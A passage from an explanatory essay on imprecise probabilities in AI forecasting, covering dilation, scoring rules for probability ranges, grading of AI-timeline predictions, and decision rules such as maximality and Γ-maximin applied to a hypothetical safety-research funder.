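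The philosopher Seamus Bradley accepts that inertia is the main alleged problem for ranges but argues that some imprecise models still do better than precise ones. Bradley judges models by whether the beliefs they produce are coherent, respond to evidence, and stay the same under irrelevant changes in how the situation is described. Walley's model with s = 2 makes the argument plausible because it needs no initial estimate and still learns quickly.

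The forecaster still has to choose s, and with only 70 failures the choice matters. The upper end for next year is 1.4% with s = 1, 2.8% with s = 2 and 12.5% with s = 10. A precise forecaster must also choose s, along with t, so inertia is no reason to prefer a single distribution. But it is a good reason to reject the rule that a forecaster should answer "0% to 100%" whenever the objective chance is unknown.

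### Evidence that widens a range

A range can also become wider after an observation, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's best-known example uses a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about, so your range for the claim is 0% to 100%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

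Let c be the probability that the claim is true. The claim faces up half the time, whatever c is. It faces up and the coin lands heads only if the claim is true and the toss is heads, so the probability of both is c/2. The probability of heads given that the claim faces up is therefore c/2 divided by 1/2, which is c. Since your range for c runs from 0% to 100%, your probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to that whole range, even though you know the coin is fair. The same would have happened if the denial had faced up, so you could have predicted the change before the toss.

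The same pattern could arise in AI forecasting when a company stops publishing its results. Some companies go quiet when progress is fast, to protect a lead, and others when it is slow, to avoid embarrassment. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 50% chance and, separately, gives a 20% to 80% chance that this company is the first kind. If each kind always goes quiet in its own case and publishes otherwise, silence widens the forecaster's probability of fast progress from 50% to a range of 20% to 80%. Continued publication would widen it to the same range.

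One reply is that this result is not a problem. Once the coin lands with the claim facing up, "heads" and "the claim is true" are either both true or both false, so uncertainty about one must also be uncertainty about the other. A precise forecaster's belief changes too. If c is 70%, the probability of heads becomes 70% when the claim faces up and 30% when the denial does.

That seems right about what to believe after the toss, but it leaves the question of whether to look. The precise forecaster's two possible updated probabilities average to the original 50%. A person with a range who values bets by their lowest expected value would pay £50 for a bet that returns £100 on heads before looking, and nothing afterwards, so they might pay to avoid free information. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid this problem, changing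 the updating rule and allowing only starting sets that cannot dilate. The second would require people to give up some ranges before seeing any evidence against them, much as they must to escape inertia.

### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

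The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty only if they report exactly what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Many natural scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, the same person would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the score would encourage exaggeration.

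Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012) that no score of this kind works for ranges. They considered scoring a range by whichever end is closer to the outcome, but "0% to 100%" would then never be penalized, so they added a penalty for width. If that penalty equals the width, an honest report of 25% to 75% receives a total penalty of 9/16 whatever the outcome, while a report of exactly 50% receives 1/4.

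A smaller charge doesn't solve the problem. The table shows the penalty for several reports. Each report's penalty is the same whether or not the event happens.

| Report | Charge equal to width | A quarter of width | A tenth of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40–60% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 25–75% | 0.56 | **0.19** | 0.11 |
| 10–90% | 0.81 | 0.21 | **0.09** |
| 0–100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

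Each charge makes one of these reports the best, and the forecaster's actual beliefs have no effect on which one it is.

No cleverer formula will help as long as the penalty is a single number that changes continuously with the report. A range has two ends that can vary separately, and no continuous formula can give every pair of ends a different number. So at least two different ranges must have the same penalty if the event happens. If one of them has a lower penalty when the event doesn't happen, reporting it is never worse, and a forecaster who believes the other range has no reason to report what they believe. If those penalties are also equal, the score cannot distinguish the two ranges.

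Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the lower and upper ends of the range separately. For the lower end, x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. The extra 1 makes the event not happening the worse outcome, so a forecaster who wants to minimise their worst-case expected penalty focuses on the lowest admissible probability and reports it honestly. A matching score does the same for the upper end. Adding the two penalties would bring the problem back, since "0% to 100%" would total 2 and "50%" would total 1.5 whatever happened. So they rank reports by one score and use the other only to break ties. This can reward honesty in one forecaster but is a poor way to compare several, because two people's lower-end scores will rarely be exactly equal, so their upper ends will rarely count.

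The result also matters for the dispute about belief. James Joyce, who used the mystery coin to defend ranges, also holds that accuracy is what makes degrees of belief rational. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general form of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

### What a score can reward instead

Others have responded by asking less of a score. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, measures a range by a weighted average of its best and worst members:

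penalty = α × (penalty of the best member) + (1 − α) × (penalty of the worst member)

A high α favours wide ranges, which are likely to include something close to the truth, while a low α favours narrow ranges, which exclude more of what is false. With α = 0.5 and the Brier score, for every genuine range there is a precise forecast that scores better. With α = 0.7, "30% to 70%" receives a penalty of 0.21 whether or not the event happens, compared with 0.22 for "40% to 60%" and 0.25 for "50%".

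So a forecaster who believes 40% to 60% should still report 30% to 70%. Konek does not regard this as a defect, arguing that α expresses how much a person cares about avoiding error compared with pinning down the truth, and that people who weigh these differently should hold different ranges on the same evidence. This makes the theorem less damaging to ranges as beliefs, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants a range's width to show how strong the evidence is.

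Konek (2023) later argues in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* that tactical reporting can even be useful. Some experts are so afraid of error that they give wider ranges than they need to, and a score that pushes them to narrow those ranges a little could bring out useful information. Officials who thought their experts were too bold might choose a score that favors wider ranges. For AI timelines, whoever sets the score would have a good deal of influence over how uncertain the experts appear.

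A forecast can also be scored by the decision it leads to. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, assume that a user picks the action with the best worst case, and they score the forecast by the resulting loss. In the earlier example of a safety programme, a range of 40% to 70% for an Automated Coder by the end of 2030 leads such a user to hire experienced researchers instead of training new ones. A precise forecast of 70% leads to the same choice, so it gets the same score. The scores differ if the user has to choose between a sure £60 and a bet that pays £100 if the Automated Coder arrives by then. With the precise forecast, the user takes the bet, which has an expected value of £70. With the range, the user takes the sure £60, because the bet's expected value could be as low as £40.

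Fröhlich and Williamson prove that this holds generally. For any one decision problem, a precise forecast can do as well as some set of probabilities. But for every rival forecast, there is at least one decision problem in which the correct set does strictly better. Ranges are therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know how readers will use the forecast, as is usual with a published AI timeline. The "correct set" here is a fact about the data, such as a series of tosses with coins of different biases, and a milestone that arrives once doesn't provide such a series.

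*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) restores honest reporting by having the user weight the two ends of the range at random. If the user announced in advance that they would average the ends, a forecaster could report 40% to 70%, 50% to 60% or just 55% and earn the same reward. So the user announces only that they will draw the weights at random after the report. The draw could select either end or anything in between, and the forecaster does best in every case by reporting both ends honestly. The method works only if forecasters judge their own prospects with the weights that the user draws. That is a concession for anyone who, like DiGiovanni, holds a range because no set of weights seemed justified, though accepting someone else's weights for the purpose of payment is a smaller concession than believing them.

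A much simpler test measures only calibration, or how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Ten forecasts of 40% to 70% pass if between four and seven of the events happen. Forecasts of 0% to 100% always pass, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of how wide the ranges are.

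### Scoring dates

Scoring is easier when the range is a range of dates from a single distribution. The interval score for an 80% interval from l to u is its width, plus a penalty if the true date x falls outside:

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance from x to the nearer end, if x is outside)

The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.2 here. With this multiplier, forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the range they believe. Moving the late end out by a year always adds 1 to the total penalty, but removes up to 10 if the date turns out to be later still. The move is worthwhile only while the chance of a later date is above 10%, so the forecaster should stop at the 90th percentile.

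The August 2026 intervals from Lifland and colleagues show how this works. The scores are in years, and lower is better.

| Automated Coder arrives | Kokotajlo (January 2027 to April 2030) | Halstead (January 2027 to January 2050) | Lifland (June 2027 to October 2070) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 3.3 | 23 | 43 |
| January 2032 | 21 | 23 | 43 |
| January 2033 | 31 | 23 | 43 |
| January 2040 | 101 | 23 | 43 |

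Kokotajlo's narrow interval gives him the best score even if the Automated Coder arrives nearly two years after the interval ends. Halstead would do better only if it arrived in about April 2032 or later. The scores measure error in years, but a forecaster who gives more than a 10% chance to "never" has no 90th percentile. For such a forecaster, it is better to apply the Brier score to the probability of arrival by a few fixed dates.

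This is consistent with the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, because the two dates are features of one distribution, while the ends of a credal set come from different distributions. A probability range of 60% to 70% for arrival by 2030 still has no strictly proper score.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in the United States, averaged interval scores at several levels. According to Konek, by November 2021 the hub built its combined forecast from the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks, giving more weight to those with better records. Epidemics produce new outcomes every week, but until the first Automated Coder arrives, AI forecasters can calculate only the minimum penalty each person will receive.

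### What rounding costs

Strictly proper scores exist for precise forecasts, so researchers can measure how much information the exact numbers contain. Friedman and colleagues found that coarsening geopolitical forecasts made them less accurate. This loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

The Brier score gives a rough measure of such losses. If a forecaster's probability p is correct, rounding it to r adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. For probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, rounding to the middle of seven equal bins adds 0.0017 on average, compared with a penalty of 0.25 for always answering 50%. Rounding matters more for rare events. Moving a correct 2% to the middle of the lowest bin, about 7%, raises the expected penalty by 13%.

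Gregory Lewis, who recommends exact numbers with a statement of resilience, argues that since forecasters' precise guesses beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, similar guesses about which actions do good in the long run should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that a range is not a random guess, so beating chance does not show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. DiGiovanni is willing to grant that severely imprecise forecasts would lose information in geopolitics, but gives three reasons why this shows little about unprecedented events.

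First, somebody has to judge how far superforecasters' skill carries over. Nobody has checked their calibration on the far future, and questions about a world with superintelligence involve causes that are absent from elections and border disputes. DiGiovanni thinks the belief about how much carries over should itself be imprecise. Second, decisions depend on many quantities, so moderate imprecision about each can leave the value of an action very imprecise. Third, evidence that the second decimal place of a probability is informative doesn't show that the third is, and the third can matter a great deal for very rare events.

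These replies are strongest for the distant consequences of AI, which are DiGiovanni's main concern. They are weaker for questions such as next year's score on a coding benchmark, where forecasters can use recent trends and will soon learn the answer. The arrival of an Automated Coder is an intermediate case, because forecasters can measure much of the progress towards it but must use judgement to decide what level the trends must reach to produce one.

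### The AI record so far

Some predictions about AI have already been tested against outcomes. A group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did in July of that year. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this as an example of experts underestimating AI.

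The Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. A range would have helped only if it had reached far higher, since even the upper end of "1% to 5%" would have scored 0.90. One miss does not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. It does favour anyone who gave a higher figure. A rival who said 23%, for example, would have given the result ten times the probability. But the case was chosen for the page because it was a surprise, so it can't show how often superforecasters are wrong about AI.

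The same page reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. These revisions show that the 2021 forecast was not resilient, but we don't yet know whether 2033 is closer to the truth than 2049.

The most detailed grading is of the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, measured the pace of progress on each quantitative prediction. A pace of 100% means the world was keeping up with the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and added a preliminary figure of 75% in July. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

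The misses behind the overall figure went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Respondents to a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 also overestimated the benchmark score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

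The grade also depends on how the graders calculate it. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the individual averages are a worse guide. Time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace compared with a central run of the original model, but at 66% compared with the published curve, which contained an error. Estimated coding uplift fell behind mainly because the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025.

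In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events unfold at 65% of the scenario's pace from April 2025, when it came out, that period moves to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90%, it would start around March 2027 and end around April 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not expect the pace to stay constant, because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly. After adjusting for that in February, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

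Such a calculation assumes that the scenario's later steps are right. The predictions for 2025 covered how fast benchmark scores, revenue and computing power would grow, but not whether AI with those scores can replace a company's programmers or whether software progress then speeds up by itself. Two forecasters could make identical benchmark forecasts for the next two years, and so receive identical marks, yet disagree by a decade about when the Automated Coder will arrive because they differ over the time horizon it needs.

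A scenario also describes a single path, so comparing its pace with real events can't show whether its authors' probabilities were good. Forecasters can test their probabilities only by publishing them for events that will soon resolve. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions systematically compare the predictions of influential models with what happens. Questions on which the models disagree would be the most useful, especially those about the link between benchmarks and real work. For example, forecasters could predict how much faster a company's engineers will work once AI reaches a given time horizon, and learn the answer long before AI can replace those engineers.

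Even seeing whether an Automated Coder exists by April 2030 would not fully settle which forecast is better. Kokotajlo's August distribution gave a 10% chance that none would exist by then, and Lifland's gave just under 50%. If none does, the evidence will favour Lifland's distribution by about five to one. A reader who had weighted the two equally should then give Lifland's about 83%. Under the standard rule, a reader who had put both in a credal set would still keep both.

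## Which option should one choose when the range does not settle the matter?

A reader who keeps two forecasts in a credal set may have to act before anyone learns which was better. In the following example, whose numbers are all invented, a funder has one grant to give. The grant's value depends on whether an Automated Coder arrives early, meaning by the end of 2030, and the funder's probability p for that ranges from 20% to 70%. The funder can support work that yields results soon, such as a one-year study of how to monitor today's AI systems, or work that yields results later, such as a doctoral programme for safety researchers. A third option is general work, such as a public record of AI accidents, which is equally useful whether or not the Automated Coder arrives early.

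| Option | Value if early | Value if late | Expected value | At p = 20% | At p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8p | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Slow work | 0 | 8 | 8 − 8p | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| General work | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Slow work has the highest expected value if p is below 37.5%, and fast work does if p is above it. The funder's range includes values on both sides of that threshold, so expected value alone cannot settle the choice.

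### Four rules and four answers

Maximality rules out an option only if one rival has a higher expected value at every admissible probability. Fast work beats general work only when p is above 31%, slow work beats general work only when p is below 44%, and fast work beats slow work only when p is above 37.5%. No option beats another across the whole range, so the funder may choose any of the three. DiGiovanni treats maximality as the natural starting point, because nobody should choose an option that is worse than a particular alternative under every admissible distribution.

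E-admissibility is stricter and permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, at some admissible probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi built his theory of choice around this test, with further conditions that depend on the person's values. Fast and slow work pass the test, but general work fails because one of the other two is better at every admissible probability.

Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), the worst-case rule from earlier examples, ranks options by their lowest expected value across the range. The lowest values are 3.6 for fast work, 2.4 for slow work and 4.5 for general work, so the funder should choose general work. The rule becomes more cautious as the range widens. With a single probability it is the same as maximising expected value, and with a range of 0% to 100% it ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Löhr and colleagues use a version of it in machine learning,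 for settings such as medicine where a rare bad decision can do great harm.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's expected value and that of the best option at the same p. Here it picks fast work, whose largest regret is 2.8. This occurs at p = 20%, where fast work is worth 3.6 and slow work 6.4. The largest regret is 3.1 for general work and 5.2 for slow work, both at p = 70%. A related method compares outcomes in separate scenarios without using probabilities.

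Maximality permits general work because no single rival beats it at every p in the range, but E-admissibility excludes it because it is never the best option. Γ-maximin selects general work because it evaluates each option at its worst p, which is 20% for fast work and 70% for slow work, although p cannot have both values at once. Minimax regret compares options at the same p, but its result can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the funder could also make a reckless grant worth 14 if arrival is late and −20 if it is early. At p = 20% this grant is the best option, worth 7.2, which raises fast work's largest regret to 3.6. General work's largest regret stays at 3.1, so minimax regret now selects general work instead of fast work, even though it would never select the reckless grant, whose largest regret is 17.4.

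### Splitting the grant

The funder may be able to split the money between options. If half the money does half the good, an even split between fast and slow work is worth half the sum of 2 + 8p and 8 − 8p, which is 5 at every p. The split beats general work by 0.5 across the whole range, so maximality now rules out general work too.

| Rule | Whole grant to one option | Any split allowed |
|---|---|---|
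| Maximality | Fast, slow or general | Fast, slow or any split between them |
| E-admissibility | Fast or slow | Fast, slow or any split between them |
| Γ-maximin | General | 50% fast, 50% slow |
| Minimax regret | Fast | 65% fast, 35% slow |

Once splits are available, maximality and E-admissibility agree. The same is true whenever the list of options is finite, the credal set is convex and includes its end points, and every mixture is allowed. Under those conditions, if an option is not best under any probability in the set, some mixture of the others beats it under all of them. An option with steady returns can still be worth choosing. If general work were worth 5.5 instead of 4.5, it would be the best option when p is between 31% and 44%, and no split could beat it across the whole credal set.

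Half the money often does less than half the good, since a doctoral programme with half a budget may never open. In that case, the funder could toss a fair coin and give the whole grant to one project. The toss also has an expected value of 5 at every p, but unlike with a split, the funder may want to change the decision once the coin has landed and they know which project is getting the money.

### When some probabilities count for more

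All four rules treat every probability from 20% to 70% as equally admissible. A funder who finds 45% much more credible than 21% may want a rule that accounts for that difference.

The decision theorist Brian Hill replaces the single credal set with a series of nested sets, from narrow to wide. If a judgement holds throughout a wide set, the person makes it with great confidence. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so the person must use a wider set for them.

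Suppose the funder uses a range of 40% to 50% for small grants and the original range of 20% to 70% for large ones. Fast work beats both alternatives at every p in the narrow range, so the funder would give a small grant to fast work under any of the four rules. Hill combines the nested sets with the worst-case rule, under which the funder would give an undivided large grant to general work.

This matches the common practice of acting on a best guess when little is at stake and being more careful when a lot is. But the funder has to supply a family of ranges and decide how quickly they widen as the stakes rise. The answer can also depend on how the funder groups decisions. Ten small grants considered separately would all go to fast work, while the same money considered as one large grant would go to general work.

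The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model, which gives the admissible probabilities weights. Weights alone would reduce the range to a single average probability. The model prevents this by applying a curved function φ to each expected value before averaging:

value of an option = w₁ × φ(expected value at p₁) + w₂ × φ(expected value at p₂) + …

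If φ rises steeply at first and then flattens, a drop in expected value at one p hurts more than an equal rise at another p helps, so the funder dislikes options whose value depends heavily on which p is right. A common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means a stronger dislike. If the funder gives equal weight to p = 20% and p = 70%, each option is equivalent to the following sure amount.

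| Option | α close to 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast work | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Slow work | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| General work | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Even split of fast and slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With α near zero, the funder maximises expected value at the average probability, 45%, and with a very large α, the funder follows Γ-maximin. In this model the two rules are ends of one scale, and the choice between them depends on attitude as well as evidence. But using it requires exact weights, and someone who holds a range because no weights seemed justified will have no better grounds for choosing them here.

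### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) that no rule for deciding with ranges is acceptable. He describes two bets on the same claim, which we can take to be that the Automated Coder arrives early.

| | Early | Late | Expected value at p = 20% | Expected value at p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$10 | −$2.50 |
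| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$5 | +$7.50 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

The funder knows that bet B will immediately follow bet A, with no new evidence in between, and cares only about the money. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain, so Elga holds that a rational person must accept at least one. A precise forecaster always accepts at least one, because bet A has a positive expected value if p is below 60% and bet B has one if p is above 40%. But for a funder with a range of 20% to 70%, each bet could have a positive or negative expected value. If the funder applies maximality to each choice separately, it permits refusing bet A and then bet B. Levi recognised that his theory had this result and accepted it, since he saw no duty to use the same distribution in both decisions.

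The funder could avoid the mistake by following a stricter rule and valuing every bet at the midpoint of the range, 45%, which would lead them to accept both bets. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If it seems wrong that evidence should require a probability of exactly 45%, it should seem just as wrong for evidence to require valuing a $100 ticket at exactly $45.

The midpoint rule has another fault, which Elga credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. People who follow it may not bet like any precise forecaster. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the chance of early arrival is at least 50%, and divides later dates into "middle" and "late". The range for early arrival is 50% to 100%, and the range for each of the others is 0% to 50%. The midpoints are 75%, 25% and 25%, which sum to 125%. If the forecaster values a $100 ticket on each period separately, they will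 pay $125 for three tickets that together return $100.

Another proposal is that acting should narrow the range. Refusing bet A makes sense only if p is at least 60%, so the funder's range could shrink to 60–70% after the refusal, which would make bet B clearly worth taking. Elga objects that the funder's belief would then change without any new evidence, just as someone torn between a rain poncho and a suede jacket would become confident of rain just by putting on the poncho.

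The funder might instead keep the range and make a plan, such as to take bet B if it refuses bet A. Elga objects by comparing two situations for Sally, who cares only about money. In the first she has just refused bet A, and in the second nobody offered it to her. Bet B would have the same consequences for her in both, so Elga sees no reason why she should have to accept it in the first but be free to refuse it in the second. Elga makes the same objection to rules that judge a sequence of choices irrational even though each choice was permissible.

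This objection is strong against anyone who decides one step at a time, because a funder who has refused the first bet can no longer get the sure $5 when bet B comes. It is weaker against someone who can make both choices together. Refusing both bets is one of four possible plans, and it is worth $5 less than accepting both at every p, so maximality rules it out when the funder applies the rule to plans. A funder who can sign one instruction covering both bets can therefore have a range and still be sure to avoid refusing both.

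Defenders of ranges have also questioned Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that these premises demand too much of sequences of choices, and that a person with ranges can make reasonable decisions over time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his conclusion.

### Paying to stay ignorant

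Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that one rule, Γ-maximin, escapes the argument without any commitment. A funder who follows it can predict their own later choice. After accepting bet A, the funder will accept bet B, since that turns a worst case of −$2.50 into a sure $5. After refusing bet A, the funder will refuse bet B, whose worst case is −$5. The choice about bet A is therefore between $5 and nothing, so the funder accepts both bets.

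But people who follow Γ-maximin can end up paying to avoid free information, as with the painted coin. Elga traces this result to Teddy Seidenfeld. The same thing can happen with the grant. Suppose an assistant tosses a fair coin, writes "fast" or "slow" on a card according to the result, and seals the card in an envelope. Unless the funder intervenes, the grant will go to whichever project is written on the card. While the envelope is sealed, this arrangement is worth 5 at every p.

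Now the assistant offers to open the envelope. If the card reads "fast", the worst case is 3.6, and if it reads "slow", the worst case is 2.4. General work is worth 4.5, so the funder would switch to it either way. A funder who foresees this would give up as much as 0.5 to keep the envelope shut.

Reading the card makes the funder worse off because it changes which p is the worst case. While the envelope is sealed, any p that is bad for fast work is good for slow work, so the two halves of the gamble balance. Once the funder has read the card, only one project counts, and it is judged at whichever end of the range is worse for it. A precise forecaster uses the same p before and after, so free information can never make their prospects worse. The smooth ambiguity model with α = 1 has the same problem as Γ-maximin. Under it, fast work is worth only 4.3, so the funder would again switch to general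 work and would pay to avoid looking.

Maximality allows the funder to open the envelope, since reading the card and then following it is still worth 5 at every p. But after reading the card, the funder may also switch to general work and end up with the 4.5 that maximality ruled out beforehand. Committing to a plan solves this problem, as it solved Elga's. Dividing the money avoids it, because there is then no card to read.

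### Does maximality permit almost anything?

Maximality leaves the funder some freedom in a small problem with known payoffs, but it may leave far too much in larger problems. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies the rule to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. It argues that many of the movement's rankings of causes conflict with the rule once we take seriously how important and hard to foresee the indirect effects of our actions are.

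For example, he compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, which in turn could affect natural resources, wild animals, innovation and perhaps the risk of extinction. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour the malaria charity and others favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits donating to either.

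In the funder's case, such effects can easily undo a clear result. An even split beats general work by 0.5 at every p. But if the funder also allows for long-run effects that could favor either choice by as much as 1, neither choice beats the other throughout the credal set, and maximality permits general work again.

DiGiovanni accepts that maximality is very permissive here but attributes this to the goal. Maximality gives sensible answers for an ordinary goal such as avoiding injury, because no plausible probability distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than staying on the pavement. Improving the total consequences of an action for everyone, forever, is far more ambitious, and we may know too little to pursue it. DiGiovanni adds that making our beliefs more precise just because we dislike what the rule permits would be motivated reasoning. Other moral reasons can still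 settle the choice, as with the pause.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to reject ranges because the results are unwelcome. It does little for a funder who aims only at good consequences and may run out of reasons before making the choice. Critics have also asked whether the gap comes from the evidence or from the rule. *A note against the maximality rule* points out that maximality depends only on the extremes of a range. In the funder's problem, it would give the same answer if the set contained only 20% and 70%. E-admissibility also uses the values in between. If general work were worth 5.5, it would be best only when p is between 31% and 44%, so E-admissibility would permit it with the full range and forbid it with the two end points alone.

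The middle of a range sometimes deserves special treatment. In the discussion thread *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, DiGiovanni considers coins whose chance of heads is known only to be between 20% and 70%, and agrees that it is reasonable to spread probability evenly over the possible biases, which centres the estimate on 45%. A 45% probability of early arrival would make fast work the funder's best choice. But a range for early arrival comes from conflicting arguments, not from a set of similar coins.

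### Mixed actions

In 2026 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online discussion site, ran an essay competition for replies to *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026). DiGiovanni argues that we understand the consequences of our actions so coarsely that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

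The main example in Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which won first prize, has three actions. One saves 100 lives if some claim is true, another saves 100 lives if it is false, and the third saves one life for certain. The probability of the claim could be anything from below 1% to above 99%, so neither of the first two actions is better than the third at every probability. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability is, so we have a reason to prefer the coin toss to the third action.

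The sure life corresponds to general work in the funder's problem. Thornley uses the general result about mixtures to argue that it is wrong to choose an action that is best under none of the admissible distributions. An action that is uniquely best under one of them is always permissible, because no other action or mixture can beat it under that distribution. Someone who can't tell which action is best could therefore pick one admissible distribution, such as the one they would give if forced to, and maximise expected value under it. Thornley says this almost returns to where the argument began.

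The funder would end up with either fast or slow work, but the reasoning doesn't determine which. Clifton objects that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an action, since the same action may look terrible under another. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one admissible view, while leaving to campaign for a pause is best on another. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

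Clifton also doubts that we should prefer a coin toss to a sure option when we prefer neither of the toss's possible results to that option. Once the coin lands, the reason for preferring the toss is gone. The funder had the same difficulty with the envelope. Thornley answers that the rule uses mixtures only to eliminate actions and never tells anyone to toss a coin. The funder should therefore drop general work and then choose fast or slow work without a toss.

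It is also hard to tell which real actions are best nowhere in the range. Thornley at first proposed comparing an action with its close neighbours. For example, a $5 gift to Make-A-Wish could hardly be better than both a $4.99 gift and a $5.01 gift, because that would require some special effect at exactly $5. A reader pointed out that the $5 gift could still be tied with its neighbours for best, and a tied action passes the test. Thornley conceded that the comparison does not work. We then have to ask whether careful reflection could ever lead us to rate the action at least as high as every alternative, which is much harder to answer.

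### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues against maximality more directly. Suppose an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from slightly below zero to a million. Under maximality, neither option is preferred, however large the upper end is. A tiny piece of evidence that raises the lower end just above zero then creates a definite preference for acting. Vinding finds it implausible that a single probability distribution can block a preference, and that so little evidence should matter so much when all the evidence before it made no difference.

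He proposes that preferences should come in degrees. If an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, runs from a low value L below zero to a high value H above zero, one simple measure is:

degree of preference = (H + L) / (H − L)

The degree of preference runs from −1 to 1 and changes gradually as the ends of the range move. Suppose a charity does a direct good of 1 and has long-run effects anywhere from −10 to 10. Its total effect is between −9 and 11, and the degree of preference is 2/20, or 0.1. If the long-run effects run from −100 to 100, the degree falls to 0.01, and it stays above zero however wide this symmetric range becomes. Under maximality, the direct good makes no difference to the choice once the possible long-run harm exceeds it.

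Vinding compares two options by taking the difference between the midpoints of their expected-value ranges and dividing it by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Fast work has a midpoint of 5.6 and slow work 4.4, each with a half-width of 2, so the degree of preference for fast work is 1.2/4 = 0.3. The degree of preference for fast work over general work, whose range has no width, is 1.1/2 = 0.55. The funder would choose fast work, but without much conviction.

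Under this measure, adding the same background event to both options can reverse the preference between them, which Clifton considers a serious fault. Vinding gives an example with four distributions.

| | Expected values under the four distributions | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

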